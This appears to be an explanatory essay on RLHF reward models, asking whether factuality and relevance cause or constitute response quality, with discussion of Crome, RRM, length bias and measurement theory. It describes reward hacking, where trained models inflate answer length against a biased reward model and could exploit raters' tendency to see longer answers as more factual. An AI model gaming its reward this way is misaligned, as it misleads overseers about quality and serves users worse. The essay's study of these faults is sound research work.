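# Whether the attributes of an AI response cause its quality or constitute it

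## Reward models, response quality and two kinds of dependence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use preference data to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then use those scores to train another model. Reward models have well-known faults, such as scoring long answers too highly. Researchers who try to repair these faults often describe them in causal terms, saying that factuality and relevance cause a response's quality, while length and formatting only accompany it in the data. Quality here means how good a response is for its prompt, and attributes are features of a response, such as factuality, relevance, length and tone.

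A response's factuality may be part of its quality, and people do not normally call a part of a thing its cause. If factuality is part of quality, it is unclear how much of the causal reasoning in this research still applies.

### From pairs of responses to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' requests. Next they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally they optimise the language model by sampling answers from it and scoring them with the reward model.

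The preferences usually come in pairs: an annotator reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, gives the reason for this format, which is that choosing between two answers is far easier than writing a good one. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the choices to scores. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

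P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability because the formula uses only the difference, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to score the responses that people chose above the ones they rejected. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.

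The reward model's scores then replace the annotators' judgments. The language model in training writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, use a common algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. A response therefore becomes more or less probable depending on how its score compares with the others in the group.

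No step in this procedure measures quality directly. Anything that helps to predict the annotators' choices can raise the score. Lambert lists some of what the single number compresses, including honesty and harmlessness but also format, length, the annotator's culture and the interface used for the comparison.

### Length as a spurious correlate

A rating is a person's or a model's judgement of a response, and is a separate event from the response. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 responses from 21 language models. They compared responses to the same prompt and adjusted for each response's model and position on the screen. Ratings were 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale for each additional standard deviation of length, the strongest association of any feature measured. They were 3.69 points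 higher for each additional standard deviation of similarity between response and prompt, which the study used as a proxy for relevance.

People also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. Longer responses may contain more information, or their length may make them seem more substantial. Under either explanation, length itself is not what makes a response good. The study cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it measured information crudely, by counting numbers and capitalised words per hundred words.

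A spurious attribute correlates with high ratings in the data but does not itself make a response better. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, define spurious correlations as associations in the training data that do not reflect true causal relationships. They add that a larger dataset does not fix the problem. If annotators favour long responses, collecting more of their choices will only measure the same bias more precisely. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are overrepresented among the chosen responses in preference datasets.

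Training against a reward model can then enlarge the slant. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, this way, its average answer on the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its score also rose, from 77.2 to 90.6, so longer answers are not necessarily worse. But on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, the smaller Qwen3-4B's responses grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, where a model gains reward in a way that fails to serve, or damages, what its designers want. A version of the training that scaled down the reward for long answers reached a score of 44.1 with 859 tokens.

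The correlation also varies with the kind of task. In the mathematical experiments of *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), standard reward models gave longer solutions markedly lower scores. Length is sometimes relevant to quality, as when someone asks for a detailed itinerary. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which weakening the link between length and reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

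### Causal graphs and structural equations

When researchers call a correlation spurious, they are contrasting it with a causal relation, usually by means of a causal graph. Each point in the graph represents a variable, and each arrow represents a direct causal influence of one variable on another. Structural equations also show how much each cause affects its effect. Each equation has one effect on the left and its direct causes on the right.

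The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 to 3, and the other inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. A rule about interventions makes these equations causal. An intervention sets one variable from outside and affects others only through it. For example, someone might produce a low flame with kerosene and a match. To represent this, one replaces the equation for the flame with Flame = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The meat then comes out rare, while the knob stays at 3.

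Wang and colleagues draw length bias in the same notation. One arrow runs from the true reward of the responses to the annotator's choice, and a second, which represents the bias, runs directly from length to the choice.

### Causing and constituting

Causal dependence is a relation between two distinct things, one of which changes the other. For example, revising for an exam raises a student's marks. The cause can occur without the effect, since a student who has revised may fall ill on the day of the exam.

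In a constitutive relation, one thing depends on another because the other is part of what it consists in. Having three sides is part of what being a triangle consists in, and the marks for question 3 are part of an exam total. If an examiner changes those marks from 6 to 8, the total rises by two, and nothing could intervene to prevent this. The marks don't cause the total, but they do cause the figure the examiner writes at the foot of the page, because the examiner has to add them up and may make a mistake.

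Philosophers of science have studied a similar contrast in mechanisms such as the brain. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) describes causation as a one-way dependence between things that do not overlap in space and time. It also discusses Carl Craver's influential account, in which constitution holds between a whole and its parts, and each depends on the other. An exam total has its parts by definition rather than by location, but the dependence is still mutual, since the total cannot change unless the marks for some question change.

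The contrast does not depend on what sort of thing can be a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, some philosophers take causes and effects to be events and others take them to be facts, while causal modellers often assume that they are the values of variables. "Nine tenths of the claims are true" gives the value of a variable just as "the knob is at 3" does. Factuality can also have effects. For example, a false claim about a train time can make someone miss the train. But it is doubtful whether quality is one of those effects.

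### Why the question arises for factuality and relevance

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) calls factuality and relevance causal drivers of quality and treats length and formatting as spurious. It defines causal attributes as "fundamental quality dimensions" that determine how good an answer is for its query. That definition fits constituents of quality at least as well as causes of it. A box's height, for example, is one of its dimensions and helps determine its volume, but we wouldn't say that the height causes the volume.

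Other work uses causal vocabulary even more loosely. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) presents an idealised model made up of a list of attributes, such as factual accuracy and length, and a weight for each, and calls this combination "reward causality". Teachers combine weighted marks into a course grade in much the same way, without supposing that the arithmetic describes a causal process. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the vocabulary to deny a connection, describing verbosity as a surface trait with no causal connection to true task success.

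A person can understand what a good answer is and still need data to find out whether long answers tend to be good. It would be strange to look for data on whether a true answer to a factual question is better than a false one, other things being equal. Anyone who thought that truth made no difference would seem to have misunderstood the question. Relevance is similar, since a response's quality is its quality as a response to a given prompt.

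This does not prove that the relation is constitutive. A bedtime story can be excellent and almost entirely untrue, so factuality is part of the quality of only some responses. People can also easily use "quality" to mean things distinct from the response, either the rating it receives or its benefit to the person who uses it. A false claim can cause a low rating when a reader notices the mistake.

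The distinction matters in practice because interventions and counterfactuals, the methods that come with causal vocabulary, were made for variables that one can set separately. Someone who changes a response's length may hope to hold its quality fixed. But if factuality is part of quality, changing factuality also changes quality, unless another part of quality changes to compensate.

### A worked example

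Let F be the share of a response's claims that are true, R the number of relevant words divided by the number of all words, and L the length in words. Define quality as

Q = F × R

The product formula is a stipulation for illustration. Real quality also involves other attributes, such as clarity and tone, and nobody has shown that factuality and relevance combine by multiplication. The formula does at least give zero to an answer that is entirely false or entirely irrelevant.

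Developers sometimes define rewards in a similar way. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) defines the reward for a correctly formatted answer as the sum of a factual-precision term, a detail term that grows with the number of factual claims, and a bonus if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer. We know without an experiment that factual precision contributes to this reward, because it is part of the definition.

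Now add a rater who responds to quality but is biased towards length:

Y = Q + 0.005 × L

The short answer has 100 words, 80 of them relevant, and 90% of its claims are true. The padded answer adds 60 words of filler that make no claims, so F stays the same while R falls. The corrected answer is the short answer with its false claims fixed.

| Answer | Relevant words | L | R | F | Quality Q | Rating Y |
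|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| Padded | 80 | 160 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| Corrected | 80 | 100 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.30 |

The rater puts the padded answer above the short one, although its quality is lower by 0.27. A reward model that reproduced these ratings would repeat the mistake. If a GRPO group contained only these two answers, their average rating would be 1.235 and the standard deviation 0.015. The padded answer would be one standard deviation above the average, so training would make it more probable despite the tiny gap in ratings. Adding the corrected answer to the group would raise the average to about 1.257, just above the padded answer's rating. But with 80 words of filler instead of 60, the padded answer would tie with the corrected one at 1.30, and with more filler it would be rated higher.

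Filler lowers quality here because it reduces the share of relevant words, not because it adds length. A 160-word answer with 128 relevant words and F = 0.9 has the same quality as the short answer, 0.72, and its rating is 1.52.

The equation for Q has the same form as the grill's equation for the gas level, one factor multiplied by another, so the form cannot settle whether the dependence is causal. The equation for Y describes a separate event, the judgement someone makes after reading the response, and a tired rater might skim and miss the false claims. No such event comes between F and Q. Raising F from 0.9 to 1.0 while R stays at 0.80 constitutes raising Q from 0.72 to 0.80, whether or not anyone reads the response.

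## How reward models are trained to follow "causal" attributes

Developers can correct a reward model's bias towards long answers if they know about it, but they cannot correct a bias that nobody has noticed. Srivastava and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, UC Berkeley, McGill University and the Mila institute, designed a method called Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling) to deal with unnoticed biases. They specify only the attributes that should count and try to train the reward model to ignore everything else. The method is based on a causal graph, but it is not obvious what the graph's most important arrow represents.

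### The graph and its assumptions

Srivastava and colleagues write Q for the query, the prompt that the answer responds to. With X in its place, so that Q can go on standing for quality, the variables are:

- X, the query
- A, the answer
- C(A), the answer's causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance
- SP(A), its spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, which may be numerous and unknown
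- R*, the true reward (R without the star remains the relevance ratio of the worked example)

An arrow runs from X to C(A), because the query determines which attributes matter. Arrows also run from X and from C(A) to R*. Two-way links between SP(A) and both X and C(A) represent correlations whose sources may be unknown. No arrow runs from SP(A) to R*.

The main assumption is that the query and the causal attributes together fix the true reward:

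R* = f*(X, C(A))

The function f* can have any form. The equation implies a conditional independence:

R* ⊥ SP(A) | X, C(A)

This means that once we know the query and the causal attributes, knowing the spurious attributes gives us no more information about the true reward. The worked example satisfies this condition if R* is quality, because a 100-word answer and a 160-word answer with the same F and R had the same quality. Length and quality may still be correlated across a dataset, for instance because the models that write the longest answers also make the fewest mistakes.

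Srivastava and colleagues also assume that the relation between X, C(A) and R* would stay the same if someone repeated the process with a different labeller or answer generator. The correlations that involve SP(A) might change. For example, if new raters added 0.001 points per word instead of 0.005, ratings would rise less steeply with length, but quality would still be F × R.

The causal attributes are worth learning because their relation to quality is stable, so a reward model that relies on them should keep working on new data. But stability doesn't show that the relation is causal. Some machine-learning methods look for predictors that hold across different settings and presume that these are the causal ones, but relations that are true by definition hold across settings too. For example, an exam total is the sum of its marks whoever takes the exam.

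### From attributes to training pairs

Ideally, the training data would contain pairs of answers that differ in one causal attribute and whatever that attribute affects, with all other circumstances of writing unchanged. Nobody can produce such pairs exactly, so Crome approximates them by having a language model rewrite answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. This model, called the "oracle", is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also chooses the attributes.

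For each query, the oracle reads two example answers and lists five attributes, with importance scores that add up to 1. For a query that asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming, it lists accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). Format is usually given as an example of a spurious attribute, but this user asked for a table. The list also includes conciseness, although length is the standard example of a spurious attribute.

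The oracle then degrades the chosen answer on one attribute at a time and upgrades the rejected answer in the same way, with instructions to leave all other attributes alone. To degrade accuracy in the global warming answer, it replaced the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with the claim that they make the sky brighter. A further prompt checks whether each rewrite changed only its target attribute. The resulting pairs rank the chosen answer above its degraded versions and the upgraded versions above the rejected answer.

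These pairs train the reward model to respond to the causal attributes. To train it to ignore other attributes, Srivastava and colleagues take two answers to the same query, attach them to an unrelated query and label the pair a tie. For example, two summaries of the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, are presented as answers to a question about programming for two kinds of serial port. Neither summary helps answer the question, so differences in length or style should not affect their scores.

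A filter then removes the pairs that are too easy. An ordinary reward model, trained only on the original data, predicts the outcome of each new pair, and the filter keeps the pair only if the prediction misses the target by more than 0.2. For example, it removes a pair if the target is 1 and the model predicts 0.9, but keeps a pair if the answers should tie and the model gives one of them a 0.9 chance of winning. The rewrites and ties enlarge the dataset to about 21 times its original size, and checking and filtering reduce it to about 3.5 times the original size.

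The reward model then trains on the original and new pairs together. Let Δ be the score of one answer minus the score of the other, and σ(Δ) the Bradley–Terry probability that the first answer wins. The total penalty is

L = Σ −log σ(Δ) + λ Σ ½ [−log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ)]

The first sum is the usual penalty for pairs with a winner, where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The second sum covers ties. Its penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 for a gap of 1 and 1.55 for a gap of 3. The weight λ is 1 in the experiments. The published formula subtracts the second sum, which must be a mistake, because subtraction would reward the model for giving tied answers different scores.

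### What a tie assumes about quality

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) had already used unrelated queries for a similar purpose. Its robust reward model is Crome's main baseline. The paper's graph has arrows from a prompt and two responses to a "contextual signal", meaning how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt. Other arrows lead from the responses alone to a "context-free artifact", such as length or bold type. The last arrows lead to a preference label. They can be causal in the ordinary sense, because the label records a choice and features of a response do lead people to choose it.

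RRM also adds two types of pair to the data. In one, a response written for the prompt is labeled better than a response borrowed from another prompt. In the other, two borrowed responses are labeled a tie. These pairs counter shortcuts such as judging responses by length. Liu and colleagues note that if 80% of the winning responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. When they trained on about 700,000 pairs, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%.

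In the worked example, F, the share of true claims, is the same whatever the prompt. Factuality measured this way depends only on the response, so the paper's definition would, oddly, count it as an artifact alongside length. It can belong to the contextual signal only in combination with something that does depend on the prompt, such as relevance.

The tie labels assume a particular way of combining F and R. If Q = F × R, two answers with no relevant words both have a quality of 0, however many of their claims are true, so a tie is correct. If quality were instead the average of F and R, an irrelevant answer with F = 1 would have a quality of 0.5 and one with F = 0.5 would have a quality of 0.25, so the tie would be wrong. Srivastava and colleagues justify the tie by treating all the causal attributes as close to zero under an unrelated query. But a summary of a play is just as accurate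 when the question is about serial ports. It is a bad answer to that question because its other merits count only if it is relevant.

The oracle's importance scores point towards a weighted sum, in which accuracy would keep its weight of 0.3 whatever happened to the other attributes, but the ties require a formula closer to a product of the attributes. Choosing between these formulas means deciding what a good answer consists of, which the preference data don't settle.

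### Results

RewardBench measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses in four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench repeats such tests after edits that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. Srivastava and colleagues reconstructed reWordBench because its creators had not released it. They also selected the RewardBench cases where the correct response is shorter.

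The figures below are percentages for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. They use the pairwise setting, in which the reward model receives both responses together and predicts the winner. RRM's average is lower than in its original study, at least partly because Srivastava and colleagues retrained it on UltraFeedback.

| Test | Plain model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
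| RewardBench average | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |
| Chat | 97.90 | 97.12 | 97.54 |
| Chat-Hard | 63.64 | 71.05 | 72.30 |
| Safety | 77.48 | 74.70 | 87.14 |
| Reasoning | 85.88 | 87.27 | 94.39 |
| reWordBench average | 59.97 | 64.68 | 72.71 |
| Correct response shorter by 100 tokens or more | 63.54 | 67.74 | 83.24 |

Crome's advantage on RewardBench is far larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.09 points for Crome and 0.12 for RRM. Most of the advantage comes from safety and reasoning. The length test is the most direct evidence against a bias towards long answers. When the minimum length gap between answers rose from 20 to 100 tokens, the plain model's accuracy fell slightly, from 65.25% to 63.54%, while Crome's stayed at about 83%.

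Crome beat RRM on 21 of reWordBench's 23 edits. The largest gains, about 50 points, came on two sets of safety questions preceded by "jailbreak" instructions, which are meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. The largest loss, 31.1 points, came on an edit that appends the losing piece of code to the winning one and vice versa.

Crome also scored below RRM on some other tests. When the reward model scored each response separately, Crome had a higher RewardBench average than RRM (85.46% against 83.46%), but its accuracy on difficult chat was 3.32 points lower. It was also less accurate than RRM on difficult chat in the pairwise setting when the base model was Qwen2.5-7B. On the newer RewardBench 2, Crome scored higher than RRM on factuality (65.26% against 55.79%), but it scored lowest of the three on precise instruction-following (31.87% against RRM's 37.50%) and mathematics (61.75%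 against 66.12%).

On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Crome scored 74.02%, the plain model 74.55% and RRM 75.20%. Crome's small loss fits the stability assumption, because a model that stops using unstable correlations loses the accuracy they provided on data where they still hold. The loss also means that Crome's gains do not come from predicting the original labels better.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the oracle, scored only 84.96% when it judged RewardBench directly, so Crome's advantage does not come simply from copying the oracle's judgement. More data doesn't explain it either, since RRM stayed at 82.55% with 50% more data. Crome was also better at choosing among answers. In one experiment, a language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. GPT-4 judged Crome's selection better in 44.79% of cases and the plain model's better in 21.88%, with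 ties in the rest.

It is less clear how much the ties contribute. On RewardBench, Crome beat RRM by 5.4 points with the ties and by 3.5 without them. On reWordBench, which tests invariance more directly, its lead was 8.1 points with the ties and 9.2 without. Another type of tie, in which the oracle rewrites the worse answer to match the better one on the causal attributes, gave the largest gain on reWordBench, 12.5 points.

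As a control, Srivastava and colleagues used five attributes they regard as commonly spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency and the use of active or passive voice. Accuracy fell, apparently by an average of 4.6 points relative to Crome, although it is not entirely clear from the chart's labels what the figure measures. The choice of attributes evidently matters, but part of the difference may arise because the oracle tailors its list to each query, while the control used the same five for all of them. Whether fluency is spurious is also debatable, since most people would consider a garbled answer worse.

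### Reading the arrow into the true reward

Srivastava and colleagues say that causal attributes "determine" the reward, a word that fits constituents as well as causes. They also say that an answer "comprises" its attributes, which describes a whole and what belongs to it. But other parts of their account are plainly causal, such as the claim that the query and the writer's habits, like wordiness, together produce the text.

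R* is labelled "Human Labelled or Ground Truth Reward", and which assumptions hold depends on which of these R* is. If R* is the label a person gives, as in the rating Y = Q + 0.005 × L, the arrow from C(A) to R* is causal, because factuality and relevance influence the person's rating. But the conditional independence fails, because length affects the rating even when the causal attributes are the same. The 100-word and 160-word answers both have F = 0.9 and R = 0.80, but their ratings are 1.22 and 1.52.

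If R* is quality, the independence holds, because length does not appear in the definition. But then the arrow from C(A) to R* represents the relation between factuality and quality, which may not be causal. The other reading of R* in the worked example makes the arrow plainly causal but breaks the independence.

An ideal rater who responded only to quality would satisfy both conditions, and Srivastava and colleagues do at one point call R* an "idealized" reward. But we can't describe this rater without saying what quality is, which again raises the question of how factuality relates to quality.

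The oracle must list mutually exclusive attributes "required to rate an answer", with weights, which resembles writing a marking scheme. Another prompt uses explicitly causal language to request elements of a response that affect each attribute. For the global warming question, one element listed as lowering accuracy is the inclusion of "irrelevant or factually incorrect details". But the presence of incorrect details constitutes an answer's inaccuracy rather than causing it.

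The attributes listed also vary with the oracle. Srivastava and colleagues compared the lists that Gemini 2.0 Flash and the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT produced for 50 queries. Two other language models counted the attributes that each pair of lists had in common, and their counts averaged 3.72 and 3.52 out of five.

### From "grounded in" to "inspired by"

In the June 2025 preprint, Srivastava and colleagues called Crome "grounded in an explicit causal model", and the abstract for a 2025 workshop used "causally-grounded". The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, uses "inspired by" instead. Its abstract describes the attributes as causally relevant, with the qualification "(or the oracle deems to be)". The main text describes the causal model as "conceptual" and the oracle's attributes as proxies. Causal attributes determine quality in the preprint but reward in the later text.

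These changes weaken the claims that the method implements the graph literally and that the oracle has found the right attributes, but they do not settle what the arrow into R* means. The graph's assumptions are the same in both versions, and the later text still defines spurious attributes as ones that do not intrinsically determine quality. An appendix still refers to Crome's "explicit grounding" in a causal graph.

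The preprint contains a mathematical result that the conference paper reduces to a remark. The result assumes that every attribute is either present or absent, and that the true reward is a quadratic polynomial of the causal attributes, which can include products of two of them. Under further idealised conditions, training on pairs in which one causal attribute flips recovers the polynomial's coefficients, with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes.

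The worked example's formula F × R is a polynomial of this type. If F and R can each be only 0 or 1, changing F from 0 to 1 changes Q from 0 to 1 when R is 1, and leaves Q at 0 when R is 0. A learner that sees enough such pairs can learn that the two attributes multiply. The theorem would therefore also apply if someone had defined the reward as F × R.

### Using the prompt's intent instead of a list

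In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the intent behind the prompt, rather than a language model's list, to decide what should count. They reason that a response that addresses a prompt should contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt. Different responses to the same prompt share its intent but vary in wordiness or flattery.

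One method uses a decoder trained on 20,000 prompts with four responses each. The decoder predicts a numerical representation of the prompt from that of a response, and a smaller error is treated as better alignment with the prompt's intent. During reward-model training, the Bradley–Terry formula includes the difference between the two responses' errors alongside the gap between their scores. When the chosen response has the smaller error, the reward model needs a wider score gap to reach the same penalty, so it learns more from that pair.

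The method raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B-it from 83.22% to 86.83%. The decoder favoured the original over a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. But in preference data, it picked the chosen response over the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, about chance. The error therefore measures something like relevance, and two responses can both be relevant while one is much better.

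Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may favour responses that are on topic but false, and they leave factuality mainly to the preference labels. The measure also conflicts with safety, because a refusal to answer a harmful request can look off-topic. They switch the extra term off in extreme cases, but accuracy on the safety category still fell from 89.73% to 88.24%. Intent can identify one of the attributes that matter, but it does not fully explain what makes an answer good.

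### What the experiments can show

Reward models trained on Crome's pairs rank responses more accurately on most benchmark tests and depend less on response length, which is good evidence that the training works. These results don't indicate whether the arrow from C(A) to R* represents attributes causing quality or constituting it.

Two teams could use Crome with the same oracle even if one believed that factuality causes quality and the other believed that it is part of quality. Both would label the corrected answer in the worked example as better than the short one, and two irrelevant answers as a tie. Their data and penalties would be identical, so their reward models would be too, apart from random variation in training. Any score on RewardBench would fit both beliefs equally well.

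The control with spurious attributes cannot show which of the two beliefs is right either, because training on accuracy should work better than training on emoji whether accuracy causes quality or is part of it. To choose between the two beliefs, one has to say whether R* is the label someone gives or the quality that the label is supposed to track.

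## What "quality" names: a property, a rating or a benefit

A traveller asks a chatbot when the last train leaves and gets the right time. She gives the answer a thumbs up, walks to the station and catches the train. The answer's "quality" could refer to a property it had as soon as the chatbot wrote it, the rating she gave it, or the benefit she got from it. Factuality relates to each of these differently, so "factuality drives quality" may be an ordinary causal claim or a confused one, depending on which of them "quality" refers to.

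### What factuality can cause

In the worked example, the property is Q. Saying that factuality drives quality in this sense is like saying that question 3 drives the exam total. A teacher who said that might only mean that students' totals differ mainly because their marks for question 3 differ. Similarly, if every answer in a batch has R = 0.8, all the differences in quality come from differences in factuality. That depends on the batch, because if all the answers were entirely true, the differences would come from relevance under the same definition of quality.

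Quality in this sense has causes. Giving a chatbot access to a timetable can make its answers more factual and therefore better. The access causes the answers to be more factual, but their factuality is part of their quality rather than a cause of it.

Factuality can also affect a rating, but only through what the rater notices. Let P be the share of the claims that the rater believes. The rating in the worked example then becomes

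Y = P × R + 0.005 × L

So far the rater has noticed every false claim, so P has equalled F. A careless rater who believes everything has P = 1 and rates the short answer 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.30, the same as the corrected answer. A rater who notices half of the false claims has P = 0.95 and rates the short answer 1.26. Correcting the answer therefore raises its rating by 0.08 with the careful rater, 0.04 with the rater who notices half of the false claims, and 0 with the careless rater, although its quality rises by 0.08 in every case. The causal claim that factuality drives ratings is therefore false for the careless rater.

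Perceived factuality can also change while actual factuality stays the same. In the study by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, people perceived longer responses as more factual. A model in training could exploit such a tendency.

The benefit comes later still, and it depends on the reader's circumstances as well as on the answer. Suppose the answer about the train makes ten claims and one of them is false. The traveller may be stranded if the false claim is the departure time, but she will probably never find out if it is the number of carriages. The answer has the same F, R and Q in both cases. A false answer can even help, for instance by making her arrive early for a train she would otherwise have missed. Factuality usually causes benefit, but no definition of quality could rule out the exceptions.

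Evidence about one of these is easily mistaken for evidence about another. If raters in an experiment ignored false claims, we could conclude that factuality did not affect their ratings, but not that false answers are as good as true ones. Similarly, defining quality partly as factuality does not guarantee that raters will reward factuality or that readers will benefit from it.

### Quality as what suitable raters would approve

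The distinction between quality and ratings may seem too sharp. Some philosophers hold that being valuable consists in people of the right kind responding to a thing in a certain way under the right conditions. In 1989, David Lewis defended a version on which something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Applied to chatbots, such a theory would imply that a response is good to the extent that suitable raters would approve of it.

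On this view, quality is a response's disposition to win approval from suitable raters, not any rating it actually receives. A response that nobody has read can still have this disposition, just as a lump of sugar can be soluble without ever touching water.

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Similarly, suitable raters may approve of an AI response because it is good, or it may be good because they would approve of it. In the first case, raters resemble measuring instruments, since their approval is a reaction to something that exists independently of them. In the second case, the "because" can't be causal, since approval that nobody ever gives can't cause anything. It means that being good consists in being something suitable raters would approve of.

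On the second view, the line between causing and constituting falls in a different place. If a suitable rater read the short answer, she would notice a false claim and think less of the answer. That process is causal, even though the reading is imagined. Her approval, in turn, constitutes the answer's quality. Factuality is therefore not part of the definition of quality, but something raters happen to respond to. We learn that they respond to it empirically, just as we learned that sugar dissolves because of its molecular structure.

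On the dispositional view, factuality causes approval, but it still does not follow that factuality causes quality. The structure of sugar causes it to dissolve when someone stirs it into tea, but it is odd to think of the structure as causing the solubility, because sugar does not first acquire its structure and then become soluble as a result.

The theory's implications depend on who counts as a suitable rater. If ordinary annotators count, their preference for longer answers is not a bias, and the padded answer in the worked example is better than the short one because the rater scores it higher. Excluding raters who respond to anything except factuality and relevance would put those two attributes back into the definition, and the theory would add nothing to Q = F × R.

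The most promising option is to describe suitable raters without mentioning the attributes they should reward. Suitable raters might be those who know the relevant facts, read to the end, understand what the user wants and have no stake in the outcome. Such raters would surely mark down a false train time, but showing this takes some argument or evidence, so the theory is informative. However, if suitable raters all developed a taste for flattery, the theory would seem to imply that flattering answers had become good. Some defenders avoid this result by tying value to the dispositions people actually have now, so that a later change of taste would not change which responses are good.

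Crome's "idealized" reward would fit this account. Its graph could then have a causal arrow from the attributes to a suitable rater's approval, but the arrow would only describe what would happen if such a rater read the response.

### Two models of socioeconomic status

Psychologists and sociologists have argued for decades about a similar relation. They study constructs, such as intelligence, job satisfaction and social standing, through indicators or measures, which are scores on particular questions or records. They disagree about whether the construct depends on its indicators or the indicators depend on the construct, and whether the dependence is causal at all.

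On the reflective model, the construct causes its indicators. Edwards and Bagozzi (2000), in *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures*, write the model as

xᵢ = λᵢξ + δᵢ

Here ξ is the construct, xᵢ is one of the indicators, λᵢ is the strength of the construct's effect on that indicator, and δᵢ is the error specific to that indicator. The model suits many attitudes. For example, an employee who feels free to make decisions at work will tend to agree with several differently worded statements about autonomy, and the answers will correlate because they have a common cause.

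On the formative model, the indicators jointly form the construct:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + ζ

Now the construct η is on the left. Each γ is the weight of one indicator, and the single error term, ζ, belongs to the construct and not to the indicators.

The standard example is socioeconomic status, with income, education and occupational prestige as its indicators. If these were reflective, a rise in status would tend to raise all three. But a pay rise increases a person's status without adding to their education. The formative model allows for this because it treats status as a weighted sum of the indicators. Suppose each is scored from 0 to 10, with a weight of 0.4 for income and 0.3 for each of the others. Leaving the error term aside, a person who scores 5 for income, 7 for education and 6 for occupation has a status of 5.9. If the pay rise lifts income to 6, status rises to 6.3 and the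 other scores can stay the same.

Formative indicators also need not correlate. A rich person may have left school early, but that is no reason to doubt that income and education both belong in the measure.

### Edwards's objection

The arrows in diagrams of the formative model run from the indicators to the construct. Most researchers describe them as causal, but *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) argues that this is a mistake. Advocates of the model usually regard the indicators as facets of the construct and warn that leaving one out removes part of it. But a cause must be distinct from its effect, so if income is part of socioeconomic status, it can't also be a cause of it.

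Edwards also argues that even if the construct is real and exists apart from its indicators, the causal arrows would still start in the wrong place, because an indicator is only a recorded score. Reporting a higher income on a survey does not improve anyone's position in society, although having more money might. The score may also be wrong, since people forget what they earn or prefer not to reveal it, and the formative model has no error term for individual scores.

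This position is stricter than the one Edwards had held with Bagozzi. In their joint article, they noted that the relation between some constructs and measures is definitional, but suggested that actual income, education and prestige, rather than the scores that measure them, cause socioeconomic status. Edwards later agreed with critics who thought that work too lenient.

Edwards recommends different remedies for different constructs. Some general constructs, such as overall job satisfaction, are separate from their facets, and researchers can measure them directly. People can report their overall satisfaction by agreeing with the statement "In general, I am satisfied with my job", and their satisfaction with their pay can then count as one of its causes. Other constructs are only labels for their parts taken together, so researchers can remove them from the model and study how the parts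 relate to other things.

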